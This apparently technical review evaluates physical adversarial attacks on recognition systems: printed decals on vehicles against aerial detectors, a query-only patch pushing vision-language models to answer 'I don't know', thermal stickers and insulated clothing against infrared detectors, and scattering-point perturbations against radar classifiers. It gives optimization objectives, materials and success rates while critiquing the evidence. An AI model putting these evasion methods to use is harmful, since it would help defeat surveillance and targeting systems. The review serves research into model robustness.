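Du and colleagues build the limits of printing into the optimization. Their software looks for the pattern that minimizes

*S* + *a* · Σ min|*p* − *c*| + *b* · Σ|*p* − *p*′|

*S* is the highest score the detector gives to any car in the picture. The middle term penalizes colors that printers can't make by adding up the distance from each pixel *p* of the pattern to the closest color *c* on a list of printable colors. The last term adds up the differences between each pixel and its neighbors *p*′, which favors smooth patterns. The weights *a* and *b* set how much attack strength the attacker gives up for printable colors and smoothness.

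Smoothness can also make the attack stronger. Woo and Lee varied the smoothness weight *b* in tests on image files, with strips of pattern pasted around cars. The strips cut detection scores by 33 percent with no smoothness term, by 79 percent with a moderate weight, and by 47 percent with a weight 16 times as large, which left the strips almost a single color. Without the term, the optimizer probably produces fine detail that does not survive resizing and random distortion.

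The list of printable colors is usually generic, but Shrestha and colleagues measured their own printer. They printed a chart of 216 colors, scanned it and compared the scanned colors with the intended ones. The median difference was 14.4 on a standard scale where people begin to notice differences of about 1 or 2. The printed colors were also 46 percent less saturated on average.

The team then used the same settings to compute two kinds of decal, one that could use colors spread evenly over the full digital range and one that could use only colors from the printed chart. They also tested a plain decal of the same size that had not been optimized against a model. The table shows how often each decal hid a vehicle in simulated drone views. The rates for the two optimized decals are averages over three runs.

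| Model | Any digital color | Printable colors only | Plain decal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 65.5% | 77.5% | 17.3% |
| SegFormer-B0 | 10.6% | 14.7% | 0.1% |
| SegFormer-B2 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| CLIPSeg, asked for "a car" | 55.3% | 43.4% | 32.6% |
| YOLOv8n | 6.2% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| RetinaNet | 5.4% | 5.1% | 3.4% |

The first three models in the table label every pixel, YOLOv8n and RetinaNet are detectors, and CLIPSeg marks whatever a text prompt names. The researchers had the weights of SegFormer-B0 and RetinaNet, so the other four rows also test whether the decals transfer to other models. The printable decal did better than the other decal on some models and worse on others, which suggests that a printer's limited colors are not much of an obstacle. The comparison probably favors the other decal, because in a simulation it keeps bright colors that a printer would dull.

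The team did not establish why the printable colors worked so well. It tried three random sets of colors that matched the printer's in number, lightness and saturation but not in hue. On SegFormer-B0, decals in these colors succeeded in 3.5, 11.3 and 13.6 percent of cases. The team ruled out saturation and the number of colors as explanations.

Much of a decal's effect comes from covering the vehicle. The printable decal made SegFormer-B0 lose 11.1 percent of the vehicle's visible pixels beneath the decal and only 1.9 percent outside it. Room on a vehicle is also limited. A simulated decal can stretch from a truck's cab to its cargo bed, but a real one would hang over the gap between them, so the researchers allowed only decals that fit on a single flat surface.

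An attacker who needs more space could paint the whole vehicle, but the pattern would then have to work on every side and from every angle. Du and colleagues noted in 2021 that earlier experiments with whole-car patterns had used simulators and at most toy cars. A vehicle covered in bright patches of color also attracts human attention, so some researchers make their patterns look like rust or natural textures. This leaves the optimizer with fewer patterns to choose from.

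### RAND's flights over a Jeep

Zhang and colleagues ran the most demanding outdoor test. A professional drone photographer filmed a Jeep as it drove through dense foliage and open high desert, from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 meters), with and without printed patches. The team attached some patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They had the weights of all three detectors, which were Faster R-CNN models trained on different images. Two were trained on overhead images of towns and one on drone footage of a Humvee in a desert.

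When the researchers pasted patches into image files before the flights, detection fell to nearly zero for all three detectors. The printed patches had much less effect. In the published examples from 100 feet, they made two detectors report the Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly that height, the camera no longer resolved the pattern clearly and the effect disappeared.

The digital and printed tests also differed in setting. The researchers pasted the digital patches into the same image collections that the detectors had learned from, but filmed the printed ones in a desert that was unfamiliar to two of the three detectors. One of those two often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch. The printed patches' weaker effect therefore reflects the change of scene as well as losses from printing and filming. The RAND report gives no success rate for the printed patches, so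 the 100-foot figure is only the approximate distance at which the researchers saw the effect fade. A patch that makes a detector report one Jeep as two objects has not hidden it, because either box could lead a reviewer to the vehicle.

The researchers concluded that in a real operation Red would plausibly have to print or paint patches at least the size of football fields, though they did not test one that large. They extrapolated the size from the distance. With the same camera, a patch has to be twice as wide to fill as many pixels from twice as far away. A patch half a meter wide at 100 feet would therefore have to be 125 meters wide at 25,000 feet, which is slightly more than the length of a football field.

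This reasoning is weak because nobody would use the same camera at both heights. Suppose the drone's lens had a field of view of 84 degrees, like the simulated camera of Shrestha and colleagues. From 100 feet, each pixel would cover about 3 centimeters and the Jeep would be about 150 pixels long. From 25,000 feet, each pixel would cover about 7 meters, so the Jeep would fit inside one and would not need a patch to hide. An aircraft that searches for vehicles from that height carries a much longer lens. If that lens also gives 3 centimeters per pixel, a patch on the Jeep looks much as it did to the drone, apart from haze.

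RAND still has a good point, because the detectors could find the Jeep at heights where the patches had stopped working. A defender can therefore choose a resolution fine enough to detect the vehicle but too coarse for the pattern to work. In the simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, the decal usually worked only when it was at least 47 pixels wide. In a satellite image with 0.3 meters per pixel, the decal would have to be about 14 meters wide, which is too big for a vehicle but only about an eighth of the length of a football field.

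The viewing angle makes the attack even harder. RAND sketches a plausible mission in which the aircraft flies at 25,000 feet, 250 kilometers away, and sees the ground at an angle of less than 2 degrees. At that angle, a flat pattern 110 meters long would look about 3 meters long, so even a pattern the size of a football field would be too small.

### Patches on cars in a street and a car park

Du and colleagues gave the attacker easier conditions. They photographed a street from a tenth floor, about 40 meters up, and a car park from a drone at 60 meters. Using 780 pictures of the street, 500 of the car park and the weights of the detector, YOLOv3, they computed patches for those exact places. They then printed the patches on coated paper, fixed them to a gray, a white and a blue car, and filmed the cars at both sites. Someone who wants to hide vehicles at their own base could photograph it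 in the same way, but would have to guess the height and type of the other side's camera.

The street tests used patches on car roofs and strips of pattern laid on the ground around the cars. The table shows how much of its normal detection score each car kept on average, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Car and conditions | Patch on the roof | Strips on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Gray, parked in the sun | 25.1% | 42.9% |
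| Gray, parked in the shade | 25.5% | not tested |
| Gray, moving | 34.3% | not tested |
| White, parked in the sun | 28.5% | 74.8% |
| White, parked in the shade | 19.7% | not tested |
| White, moving | 28.6% | not tested |

The roof patches worked about as well on moving cars as on parked ones, or slightly less well. In image files, the ground strips cut scores in the street by 81 percent, compared with 71 percent for the roof patch, but outdoors the roof patch was the stronger attack. Woo and Lee suggest that ground strips must line up exactly with the car, which software can guarantee and a driver can't, while a roof patch moves with the car. The strips were also only 20 centimeters wide, so they would be among the first details a camera loses as it gets farther away.

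A patch can lower a car's score without making the detector miss the car. In the car park, the cars scored above 0.9 without patches, and the researchers used a threshold of 0.5 when they collected detections. The white car kept 75 percent of its score, so its average stayed well above 0.5 and the detector would usually still have reported it. The gray car kept 51 percent, which put it near the threshold. Only the blue car, which kept 21 percent, would have disappeared from most frames.

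The outdoor tests also had no control patch with a random pattern of the same size. The researchers only compared cars with optimized patches to cars without any patch. Random patterns had also lowered scores in their image files, so covering the roof probably caused some of the outdoor effect.

Woo and Lee's results suggest that simply covering the roof could account for a large share of a patch's effect. In image files, their detector's accuracy score fell from 56.2 on unaltered pictures to 6.0 with optimized roof patches and 20.0 with random ones, so covering the roof with any pattern accounted for about 70 percent of the loss. Optimization made more difference to the detection scores in the same test, which fell by 29 percent with random patches and 73 percent with optimized ones.

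Woo and Lee's paper is framed as a study of the gap between an attack's digital and physical effects, but only its digital results are new. All eleven of its outdoor figures match those in Du and colleagues' 2021 study, which the table caption cites, so the paper does not confirm that experiment.

### Model cars and a bound on the effect

Shrestha and colleagues tested their printable decal on two die-cast model cars instead of full-size ones. This is legitimate in principle, because a photograph does not reveal absolute size. An object of length *L* at distance *d* covers

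*fL* / *d*

pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. If both *L* and *d* shrink by the same factor, the result stays the same. For example, a 1:24 model seen from 1.25 meters covers as many pixels as the real car seen from 30 meters.

The team took 24 pairs of photographs, each with and without the decal from the same position, and ran them through RetinaNet, whose weights they had used to compute the decal. In 21 pairs, the distance corresponded to an altitude within the range they had simulated, between about 21 and 49 meters. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 pictures without a decal, and the decal hid it in none. From zero successes in 21 attempts, they calculated with 95 percent confidence that the true success rate is at most

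1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 13.3 percent.

This is weaker evidence against printed decals than it looks. The success rate in their simulations of near-vertical views was 12.1 percent, which is below the bound. If printing had not weakened the decal and that rate applied, all 21 attempts would still fail about 7 percent of the time. The researchers say their sample is too small to show a gap between simulation and reality.

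The upper limit is probably also too low, because it assumes the 21 pairs are independent. They come from only seven camera positions, with three kinds of light at each. If the three pairs from one position tend to succeed or fail together, there are effectively seven attempts, and the same formula gives an upper limit of 35 percent.

The three remaining pairs were closer than the simulated range, at altitudes equivalent to less than 19 meters. Without the decal, the detector found the vehicle in two of them, and the decal hid it in one of those two. One success is too few to estimate a rate, but it fits the pattern that decals work best at close range. The researchers photographed the model vehicles indoors and on a driveway, from almost directly above, and warn against applying their bound to full-size vehicles outdoors.

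### Where RAND's doubts hold

Shrestha and colleagues cite two other studies, which they call independent, that also found printed patches less effective than digital ones. One is by Woo and Lee, whose outdoor figures are from 2021. The other is Hartnett and colleagues' *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). Hartnett also co-wrote the RAND report, and the paper probably describes the same flights. If so, five papers contain only three separate experiments with printed patterns, all on conventional detectors whose weights the researchers had.

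| Experiment | View | Detector | Result with printed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep in the desert | Drone video, up to 120 m | Three versions of Faster R-CNN | Disrupted detection up to about 30 m |
| Cars in a street and a car park | Building at 40 m, drone at 60 m | YOLOv3 | Scores cut by 25 to 80 percent |
| Model cars | Photographs equivalent to 21–49 m | RetinaNet | No success in 21 attempts |

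Du and colleagues got clear effects at 40 and 60 meters, above the 100 feet (about 30 meters) at which RAND's patches stopped working. The two results are compatible because the height limit depends on the camera, the size of the patch and the detector. Du and colleagues computed each patch for one known place, while RAND's patches had to work along a whole route through changing terrain. Lowering a detector's score for a vehicle is also easier than making the vehicle disappear from the results.

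The RAND report states that a mobile vehicle cannot feasibly carry patches on its roof or in its camouflage paint. The moving cars with roof patches, seen from the height of a tenth-floor balcony, show that this claim is too strong. A small drone watching a street from a few dozen meters up could face a similar attack if the opponent has its detector's weights and knows roughly how it flies. RAND's doubts are well founded for satellites and high-flying aircraft that cover large areas at coarse resolution, and the evidence comes as much from simulated altitude tests and pixel counts as from the flights.

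Controls in the later studies also support RAND's broader argument that Red usually has cheaper and better ways to hide a vehicle. If a random pattern or a plain decal achieves a good part of an optimized patch's effect, a tarpaulin may do more than the patch, and using one doesn't require a detector's weights. None of this applies directly to VLMs, which the RAND team did not test.

### Patches for vision-language models

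Of the models in these aerial studies, CLIPSeg is the closest to a VLM. It uses the CLIP encoder, as several VLMs do, and finds whatever the user describes in words. In the simulated drone views, a plain decal made it miss the vehicle in about a third of cases when the prompt was "a car." With the prompt "a vehicle seen from above," it could not find the vehicles even without a decal, so the researchers reported no attack success rate. An encoder trained mostly on ground-level pictures may be easy to attack in aerial images, but it is also unreliable on them without any attack.

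Liu, Chen and Hu (2026), in *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models*, designed a printable patch for VLMs directly. They assume that the attacker has no weights and sees only the model's answers. The attack therefore uses no gradients computed through the model and estimates a direction from queries instead:

1. Start with a natural-looking picture of an object as the patch.
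2. Add many slightly different random changes to it and show each version to the model.
3. Compare each answer with the target sentence, and give the change a plus if the answer is similar enough and a minus if it is not.
4. Average the changes with these signs and move the patch a small step in the resulting direction.

The attacker repeats this many times. The method depends heavily on the threshold in step 3, which needs to separate slightly better answers from slightly worse ones. If every answer falls on the same side, all the changes get the same sign, and their average is just another random change.

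Two further terms in the loss keep the patch inconspicuous. One favors patches that share information with the areas around them, and the other keeps the patch's mix of coarse and fine detail close to the picture's. To prepare the patch for real cameras, the researchers change the lighting, bend and rotate the patch as if it were on moving fabric, and shift the background.

The attack was tested on LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2 with three sets of pictures. It aimed to make each model answer "I don't know," and the models gave exactly that answer in 84.5 to 90.1 percent of cases, depending on the model and pictures. The earlier attacks in the comparison use a model's weights, and the best of them reached 72.7 to 84.7 percent.

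It is surprising that an attacker without the model's weights did better than one with them, since the second can do everything the first can. The result may reflect how the earlier methods were set up more than the value of the weights. Getting a model to answer "I don't know" is also easier than getting it to describe a missile launcher as a farm truck, because a model may give that answer whenever part of a picture confuses it. But "I don't know" could be enough for an opponent who only wants to hide something from an automated filter.

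These success rates come from patches that the researchers pasted into image files, so they are weak evidence about printed patches. Liu and colleagues also report physical experiments, which they take as evidence that the attack is robust. The simulated distortions are also mild. They make the patch at most 15 percent larger or smaller, so a patch designed for a camera 10 meters away covers distances from about 8.7 to 11.8 meters. That may be enough for a person who walks past a fixed camera. For a drone that flies between 20 and 60 meters, the patch's apparent size varies by a factor of three.

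An opponent could not query a classified system, so they would have to optimize the patch on a public VLM and hope that it transfers. All four models in the study are also several years old. Since VLMs can read text, an opponent may get further with a printed sign than with an optimized patch.

### Light instead of ink

An attacker can also change the light falling on an object instead of its surface. A projector or colored lamp leaves no trace once it is switched off, and the attacker can change the pattern without repainting anything. Lamps also have only a few settings, such as position, color and brightness, so an attacker who can query a model could find a combination that causes errors by trial and error, without gradients.

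Sunlight is the main obstacle to projecting adversarial patterns outdoors. Direct sunlight delivers about 100,000 lux, the unit for light falling on a surface. A strong conference projector with 5,000 lumens, spread over a car roof of 2 square meters, adds 2,500 lux, or 2.5 percent. On a light-colored roof that a camera records at brightness 200, this would change the value by about 5 steps. Studies of image files commonly allow changes of up to 8 steps, and a projected pattern would need to be much stronger than that to survive being recorded by a camera. Unlike ink, projected light also cannot darken a surface.

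After dark, however, the same projector's light would be 250 times as strong as that of a street lamp giving 10 lux. But a brightly patterned car roof is conspicuous on a dark road, and someone has to keep a projector above it. Militaries also rely heavily at night on thermal cameras, which register heat rather than visible light.

Ordinary changes in light matter less than height and angle, at least for printed patterns. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, the decal's success rate on SegFormer-B0 was 17.4 percent in morning light, 11.8 percent at midday and 10.8 percent in the evening. Over the range of altitudes they tested, the success rate fell from 69.1 to 3.6 percent. On the street where Du and colleagues filmed, a parked gray car kept about a quarter of its score in both sun and shade, while a white one kept 28.5 percent in the sun and 19.7 percent in the shade.

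## Attacks on infrared recognition

Armed forces use thermal cameras to watch people and vehicles at night, and software analyzes the footage with the same kinds of neural network used for daylight images. An opponent can compute a pattern to fool these networks the same way they would for daylight images, but the pattern must consist of differences in heat instead of color.

### What a thermal camera records

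The cameras in most published experiments are sensitive to long-wave infrared, at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometers, where everyday objects glow with their own heat. The strength of the glow depends on a surface's temperature and on its emissivity, the share of the maximum possible radiation that it gives off. An opaque surface reflects its surroundings with the remaining share, so the camera receives roughly

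*R* = *e*σ*T*⁴ + (1 − *e*)σ*T*ₛ⁴

where *e* is the emissivity, *T* the temperature of the surface and *T*ₛ that of its surroundings, both in kelvin, and σ is a physical constant.

Ordinary inks and paints have nearly the same emissivity, about 0.9, whatever their color. A thermal camera therefore can't distinguish red from blue ink at the same temperature, and a printed adversarial pattern looks like a blank sheet. In strong sun, dark ink warms up more than light ink and may leave a faint trace of the pattern, but the camera still doesn't record the colors computed for the attack.

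To change how an object looks in infrared, an attacker has to change its temperature or its emissivity. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an emissivity of around 0.8 for a car's surface and 0.1 for aluminum. If a car and the aluminum film stuck to it are both at 40°C and their surroundings are at 25°C, the paintwork appears to be at about 37°C and the film at about 27°C. A pattern made with the film disappears once the car cools to 25°C.

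### Clothing that hides people

The first methods used heat sources. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes a board of small light bulbs that degraded a detector's performance by 34.48 percent when people held it. Insulating clothing with a pattern like a QR code degraded the detector YOLOv3 by 64.6 percent. In *HOTCOLD Block* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues hid people with warming and cooling paste. *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (2023) describes hot and cold blocks placed inside clothing, where people without an infrared camera would hardly notice them. Researchers moved toward passive materials partly because heated patterns blur as the heat spreads and drain their batteries.

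The most careful test on people is in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The team fixed pieces of insulation inside a coat. The insulation holds back body heat, so those parts of the coat's outer surface look cooler to a thermal camera. Volunteers turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 meters from a real thermal camera, and the researchers ran 6,000 images through YOLOv9, a detector whose weights they had. The table shows how often it missed the person.

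| Clothing | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Insulation placed at random | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Insulation in the computed pattern | 80.1% | 76.9% |

The random pattern is far less effective than the computed one, so covering body heat does not fully explain the effect. The same group had found that fully insulated clothing works poorly, which suggests that the arrangement of warm and cool areas matters more than the total amount of heat. However, the researchers counted a person as detected only if the detector's score reached 0.7. In their simulations, the attack succeeds less often at lower thresholds, which an operator who can tolerate false alarms would probably choose.

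### Film on real cars

In the car study, Zhu and colleagues built a 3D model of a car from infrared photographs, because a car's engine makes some parts much hotter than others. They used the model to compute the shapes of the stickers, then cut the stickers from aluminum film and put them on two real cars. They filmed the cars in parking lots above and below ground and ran Faster R-CNN, a detector whose weights they had, on 3,688 images. With the engines running, the detector missed the car in 91.49 percent of images with the computed stickers, 6.21 percent with random ones and 0.66 percent with none.

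This result is much clearer than those for printed roof patches, where random patterns caused much of the effect. The computed shapes also hid the car from six other detectors in 73 to 96 percent of cases, but only in rendered images. In the physical test, the camera stood 1 to 2 meters above the ground, so the test gives little evidence about a drone overhead.

Success rates also depend on who runs the test. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) reports a rate above 90 percent for insulating patches on pedestrians and vehicles. When Zhu and colleagues applied the same method to the rendered car in their car study, the rate was 15 percent. They checked the published code and found that it computes a new pattern for each image, while their own stickers had to work from every side. Researchers also have little reason to tune a rival's method well,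 so the true gap is probably smaller.

### Patterns that depend on the background

At China's National University of Defense Technology, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) developed *AdvDyn*, a patch worn on the upper body. They made the first versions from aluminum foil and insulating tape and filmed people wearing them. The indoor tests covered distances of 2 to 8 meters. The table shows how often each pattern hid the wearer.

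| Pattern | Indoors | Countryside | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94.5% | 82.4% | 52.8% |
| Made for the countryside | 93.3% | 91.2% | 31.0% |
| Made for the city | 93.7% | 68.6% | 80.4% |

A pattern made for the wrong surroundings can do worse than the general one. The team therefore built a panel of 24 elements that change their emissivity electrically, so the wearer can switch patterns. When the pattern matched the surroundings, the panel hid the wearer in 82.4 percent of cases in the countryside and 56.3 percent in the city, about 14 percentage points better than when it didn't match.

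So switching helps the panel, but the general foil patch had already reached 82.4 and 52.8 percent without any electronics. According to the abstract, dynamic patches reached rates of up to 91.55 percent, but in the results only foil exceeded 90 percent outdoors. The panel is probably weaker partly because its emissivity changes by only 0.32, less than half the difference between aluminum and a car's surface. The general pattern's success in image files also depended on the detector, at 81 percent against YOLOv5 and 24 percent against the newer YOLOv8.

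### Wind, time of day and engine heat

Engine heat made little difference in the car study. An hour after the researchers switched off the engines, the success rate was 88.42 percent, about 3 points lower than with the engines running. But a car is still fairly warm after an hour, and according to the formula, the film should stand out less as the car approaches the temperature of its surroundings. The result may therefore not hold for a vehicle parked overnight.

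When a thermal camera views the roof from above, the film reflects the sky, and a clear sky can look far colder than the air. If the sky looks like a surface at −20°C and the roof is at 25°C, the paintwork looks like 18°C and the film like −14°C, even with a cold engine. Low cloud removes most of that contrast, so the same film could stand out one night and be barely visible the next. An analyst might well notice it when it stands out.

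Objects and the ground often reach the same temperature shortly after sunrise and around sunset, so both the vehicle and any pattern on it fade in infrared images. Hot weather makes the insulated coat less effective, because above about 30°C the insulation comes close to body temperature.

Wind brings surfaces closer to air temperature, which weakens both the attack pattern and the target's own heat signature. It should affect heated patterns most, since their edges also blur. The success rates above don't separate calm days from windy ones, so the size of this effect is unknown.

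### From a few meters to military ranges

Chen and colleagues measured success rates for people at distances of about 2 to 13 meters. They also tested beyond 15 meters and describe the performance as consistent, but they give no success rates for those tests.

A thermal camera with an image 640 pixels wide and a 25-degree lens shows a person 7 meters away as about 370 pixels tall. With a 2-degree lens, the same person is about 32 pixels tall at 1 kilometer, and a 4.5-meter car is about 16 pixels long at 5 kilometers. Both are smaller than the 47 pixels that the decals simulated by Shrestha and colleagues usually needed.

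Infrared optics also blur more than visible-light optics, because the wavelength is about 20 times as long. At 10 micrometers, a lens 10 centimeters wide cannot separate points less than about 12 centimeters apart at 1 kilometer, however many pixels the sensor has. Many long-range military sensors blur less because they use a shorter infrared band, 3 to 5 micrometers, but Chen and colleagues designed their patch only for the long-wave band.

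The physical tests described here all used footage of people or cars. Their results don't necessarily apply to aircraft, which have hot exhausts, fast airflow over their surfaces and often a cold sky behind them.

### Two kinds of camera, and the camera's own processing

To fool both visible-light and infrared cameras, an attacker needs materials with both the right color and the right emissivity. *MEC-Patch* (2026) limits its optimizer to a library of about 20 industrial materials with known values for both, so it can select only combinations that a material in the library has. The evaluation uses image collections, including matched visible and infrared drone views of vehicles. In the car study's rendered infrared images, an earlier patch meant for both kinds of camera hid the car from Faster R-CNN in only 20 percent of cases.

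An attacker can also exploit the way the camera processes its readings. Many thermal cameras adjust their gray scale to the hottest and coldest things in view, so a very hot object can change how everything else in the image looks. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, describes an experiment that manipulated several processing stages of this kind in commercial cameras. Accuracy fell by roughly 50 percent for pedestrian detection and by 45 percent for a system that combined visible and thermal images. Military cameras may process their readings differently.

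### A cold patch against vision-language models

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, tested a physical patch on infrared versions of VLMs and their encoders. Some of the researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. They searched for a pattern that moves the encoder's vector for a picture of a person away from the vectors typical of people. The search needs the encoder's vectors but not its gradients.

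The researchers made the pattern from cold packs, wore it under an outer garment and filmed it with a thermal camera. A CLIP encoder used as a classifier gave the wearer a label other than "person" in 70.76 percent of frames indoors, at 6.2 to 11 meters, and in 73.96 percent outdoors, at 7.8 to 12.6 meters. These figures do not cover models that write answers, and they do not include a rate for the same wearer without the pattern.

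The evidence that these attacks affect written answers comes from image files. On six VLMs, a judge model's score for the captions fell by 15 to 20 points out of 100, and the share of questions answered correctly fell by 16 to 23 percentage points, though many answers were still right. A patch made on OpenAI's CLIP succeeded in 94 percent of cases on that encoder but in only 14 to 51 percent on three others. The researchers adapted the models using infrared images that software had generated from ordinary photographs, so models trained on real thermal footage might behave differently.

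### AirflowAttack

*AirflowAttack* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) targets VLMs that read overhead infrared images, a task closer to surveillance work. The researchers computed a single perturbation on one surrogate, a CLIP encoder, and added it unchanged to every image. The optimizer starts from a texture that resembles turbulent warm air and adjusts it to lower the encoder's confidence in its original answer.

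The perturbation changed the encoder's top label on 48.5 percent of 9,720 images, averaged over five encoders. The five include the surrogate, at 54.2 percent, and the other four average 47.1 percent. These rates count every changed label as a success, even when the new label is not an error. In one of the paper's examples, "grey river" becomes "river."

Four simple disturbances, such as stripes that imitate sensor noise, changed the label in 27.7 to 37.0 percent of cases without any optimization. In another test on a smaller set, the airflow texture alone changed the label in 38.5 percent of cases, compared with 47.9 percent for the full method. Most of the effect therefore comes from simply adding a disturbance of this kind. The method also had a large budget, with brightness changes of up to 100 of 255 steps allowed, although the average change was only about 3.4 steps.

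The researchers then gave 1,000 altered images to six VLMs and asked what kind of scene each showed. The table gives the share of correct answers. The last column gives the result for whichever simple disturbance lowered accuracy the most.

| Model | Unaltered | AirflowAttack | Simple disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 35.2% | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 23.7% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.5% | 16.2% | 14.4% |
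| LLaVA-1.6 | 23.5% | 16.2% | 16.7% |
| GeoChat | 24.3% | 19.4% | 19.8% |
| H2RSVLM | 24.3% | 20.4% | 18.8% |

InstructBLIP had the largest relative loss, 38.2 percent, from a drop of 9 points. The models were already wrong about most of the unaltered images, and AirflowAttack did more damage than the most damaging simple disturbance on only three of the six models. These results are good evidence that the models are fragile on such images, but weak evidence that an opponent gains much by computing a perturbation.

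Su and colleagues also report that the attack made some models more confident and led them to describe the added texture as real heat patterns. They base this on a score for identifying infrared cues, which rose from 86.6 to 94.4 percent on Qwen2.5-VL and from 81.1 to 82.9 percent on InstructBLIP, but fell on the other four models. The simple disturbances raised it about as much on the same two models. The score also measures accuracy rather than confidence, so the paper's sample answers, in which models describe heat patterns that aren't there, support the claim better.

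The airflow in the study is a computed texture that the researchers added to image files, and they write that producing it physically with controlled heat sources "remains to be demonstrated." Producing it would be hard. Thermal cameras use the 8 to 14 micrometer band because air is nearly transparent there, so warm air mostly distorts the view behind it instead of adding a bright pattern. Real air also moves, while the perturbation stays fixed to the frame. For now, an attacker would need to alter the image file or the video feed to use AirflowAttack.

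## Attacks on synthetic aperture radar recognition

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out its own microwaves, which pass through the cloud that blocks visible-light and thermal cameras. In June 2025, the companies ICEYE and Capella Space operated 55 SAR satellites between them, according to *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), a study of simulated attacks on radar recognition. The images are hard to interpret without special training, so armed forces have a strong reason to let software read them. A radar doesn't record color, so an attacker can't alter its images with a printed pattern.

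### How a radar forms an image

An aircraft or satellite flies along a track and sends pulses out to one side. Each pulse returns as a mixture of echoes from everything in the scene. The delay of an echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. The radar can separate two points if their distances differ by at least

*c* / 2*B*

where *c* is the speed of light and *B* is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies in the pulse. The radar behind the best-known research images had a bandwidth of 591 megahertz, which gives about 0.25 meters.

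A radar needs a narrow beam, and therefore a wide antenna, to separate points that lie side by side at the same distance. With a wavelength of 3.1 centimeters, an ordinary antenna would have to be about 500 meters wide to separate points 0.3 meters apart from 5 kilometers away. SAR instead moves a small antenna along a track. As the antenna moves, its distance to each point on the ground changes in a slightly different way, and so does the phase of that point's echo (the echo's position in the wave's cycle). For each pixel, software lines up the phases that a point there would produce and adds up all the echoes. The echoes from that point reinforce one another, and the rest mostly cancel.

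In this example, the aircraft has to collect echoes along about 260 meters of track. At twice the distance, it needs twice the track to get the same resolution. An object can therefore look much the same to a radar from 5 kilometers as from 500 kilometers. The printed patches, by contrast, faded from RAND's drone footage above 100 feet.

### Why corners are bright

A smooth, flat surface reflects a pulse away from the radar like a mirror, so calm water looks dark. Three metal plates that meet at right angles send the pulse straight back to the radar, because each of its three bounces reverses one of the three components of its direction. Tanks and trucks have many places where plates and fittings meet at such angles, so they look like clusters of bright points in a SAR image. The pulses don't reach the area behind the vehicle, which appears as a dark radar shadow.

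A corner reflector is a piece of metal made to return a strong radar echo. Zhang and colleagues at RAND state that one a foot wide can have a radar cross section of 500 square meters, about the same as a metal sphere 25 meters across.

An attacker who alters the scene can't set a pixel directly. In the radar that Lemeire and colleagues simulated, each pixel combines roughly 6,000 echoes, and a change must have the right delay and phase in all of them. A metal object placed in the scene meets this requirement, but its echo also spreads into neighboring pixels, so the attacker can't draw an arbitrary pattern. Darkening a pixel is harder because the attacker has to cover the metal with something that absorbs microwaves or send a second signal that cancels the echo.

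### Ten vehicles from the 1990s

Most research on these attacks uses MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a collection of images that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded in the 1990s. An airborne radar from Sandia National Laboratories recorded ten types of ground vehicle, mostly Soviet designs such as the T-72 tank, from all sides at one-foot resolution. Each image is 128 pixels square and has a single vehicle near the center.

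The collection is an easy test for a classifier. In the standard split, researchers train on 2,747 images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal and test on 2,425 taken from 15 degrees. Both sets show the same individual vehicles, and all the images of a given type show the same piece of ground. A classifier that gets 99 percent right may therefore have learned to recognize these ten vehicles and their surroundings rather than ten types of vehicle. The collection includes images from much steeper angles for only three of the types.

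MSTAR's small, cropped images also limit what an attack on them can show. Every image contains a vehicle, and the classifier has to choose one of ten labels, so an attack can make it label a tank as a truck but can't make it miss the tank entirely. Researchers keep using the collection because flights are expensive and many military images are secret. Lemeire and colleagues add that other public radar collections lack repeated views of the same object from many directions.

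### Noise added to the file

The first attacks on radar classifiers treated the images as grayscale photographs and used gradient methods developed for ordinary pictures. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) reviews these studies, which found that extremely small changes fooled the classifiers, that perturbations transferred well between models, and that more complex models were more vulnerable. The researchers computed the noise and added it to files of real radar images.

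This noise doesn't correspond to anything on the ground, so an attacker would have to break into the radar's data feed to use it, as in TNO's attack on a camera's video. Peng and colleagues also found that noise and filtering weaken such tiny changes, but an intruder who adds the changes at the end of the processing chain would avoid most of this weakening.

### Perturbations made of scattering points

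Peng and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, allowed only changes that radar echoes could plausibly produce. A standard model describes an echo as the sum of a few scattering points, each with a position, strength, length and orientation. The model also describes how each point's echo varies with frequency and viewing angle, which distinguishes a corner from, say, a cylinder. The attacker searches for the properties θ that

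maximize *L*(*f*(*x* + *I*(θ)), *y*)

where *x* is the original image, *y* is the correct label and *I*(θ) is the image that the added points would produce. The optimization adjusts a handful of physical properties instead of thousands of pixels.

The attack was tested on 1,000 MSTAR images that all eight classifiers had labeled correctly. One added point fooled the classifiers in an average of 53.7 percent of cases, two points in 77.1 percent, and three in 87.2 percent. These rates apply to an attacker who has the classifier's weights. Three-point attacks worked much less well on classifiers other than the one they were made on. Those made on VGG11 fooled the other seven in an average of 33.0 percent of cases.

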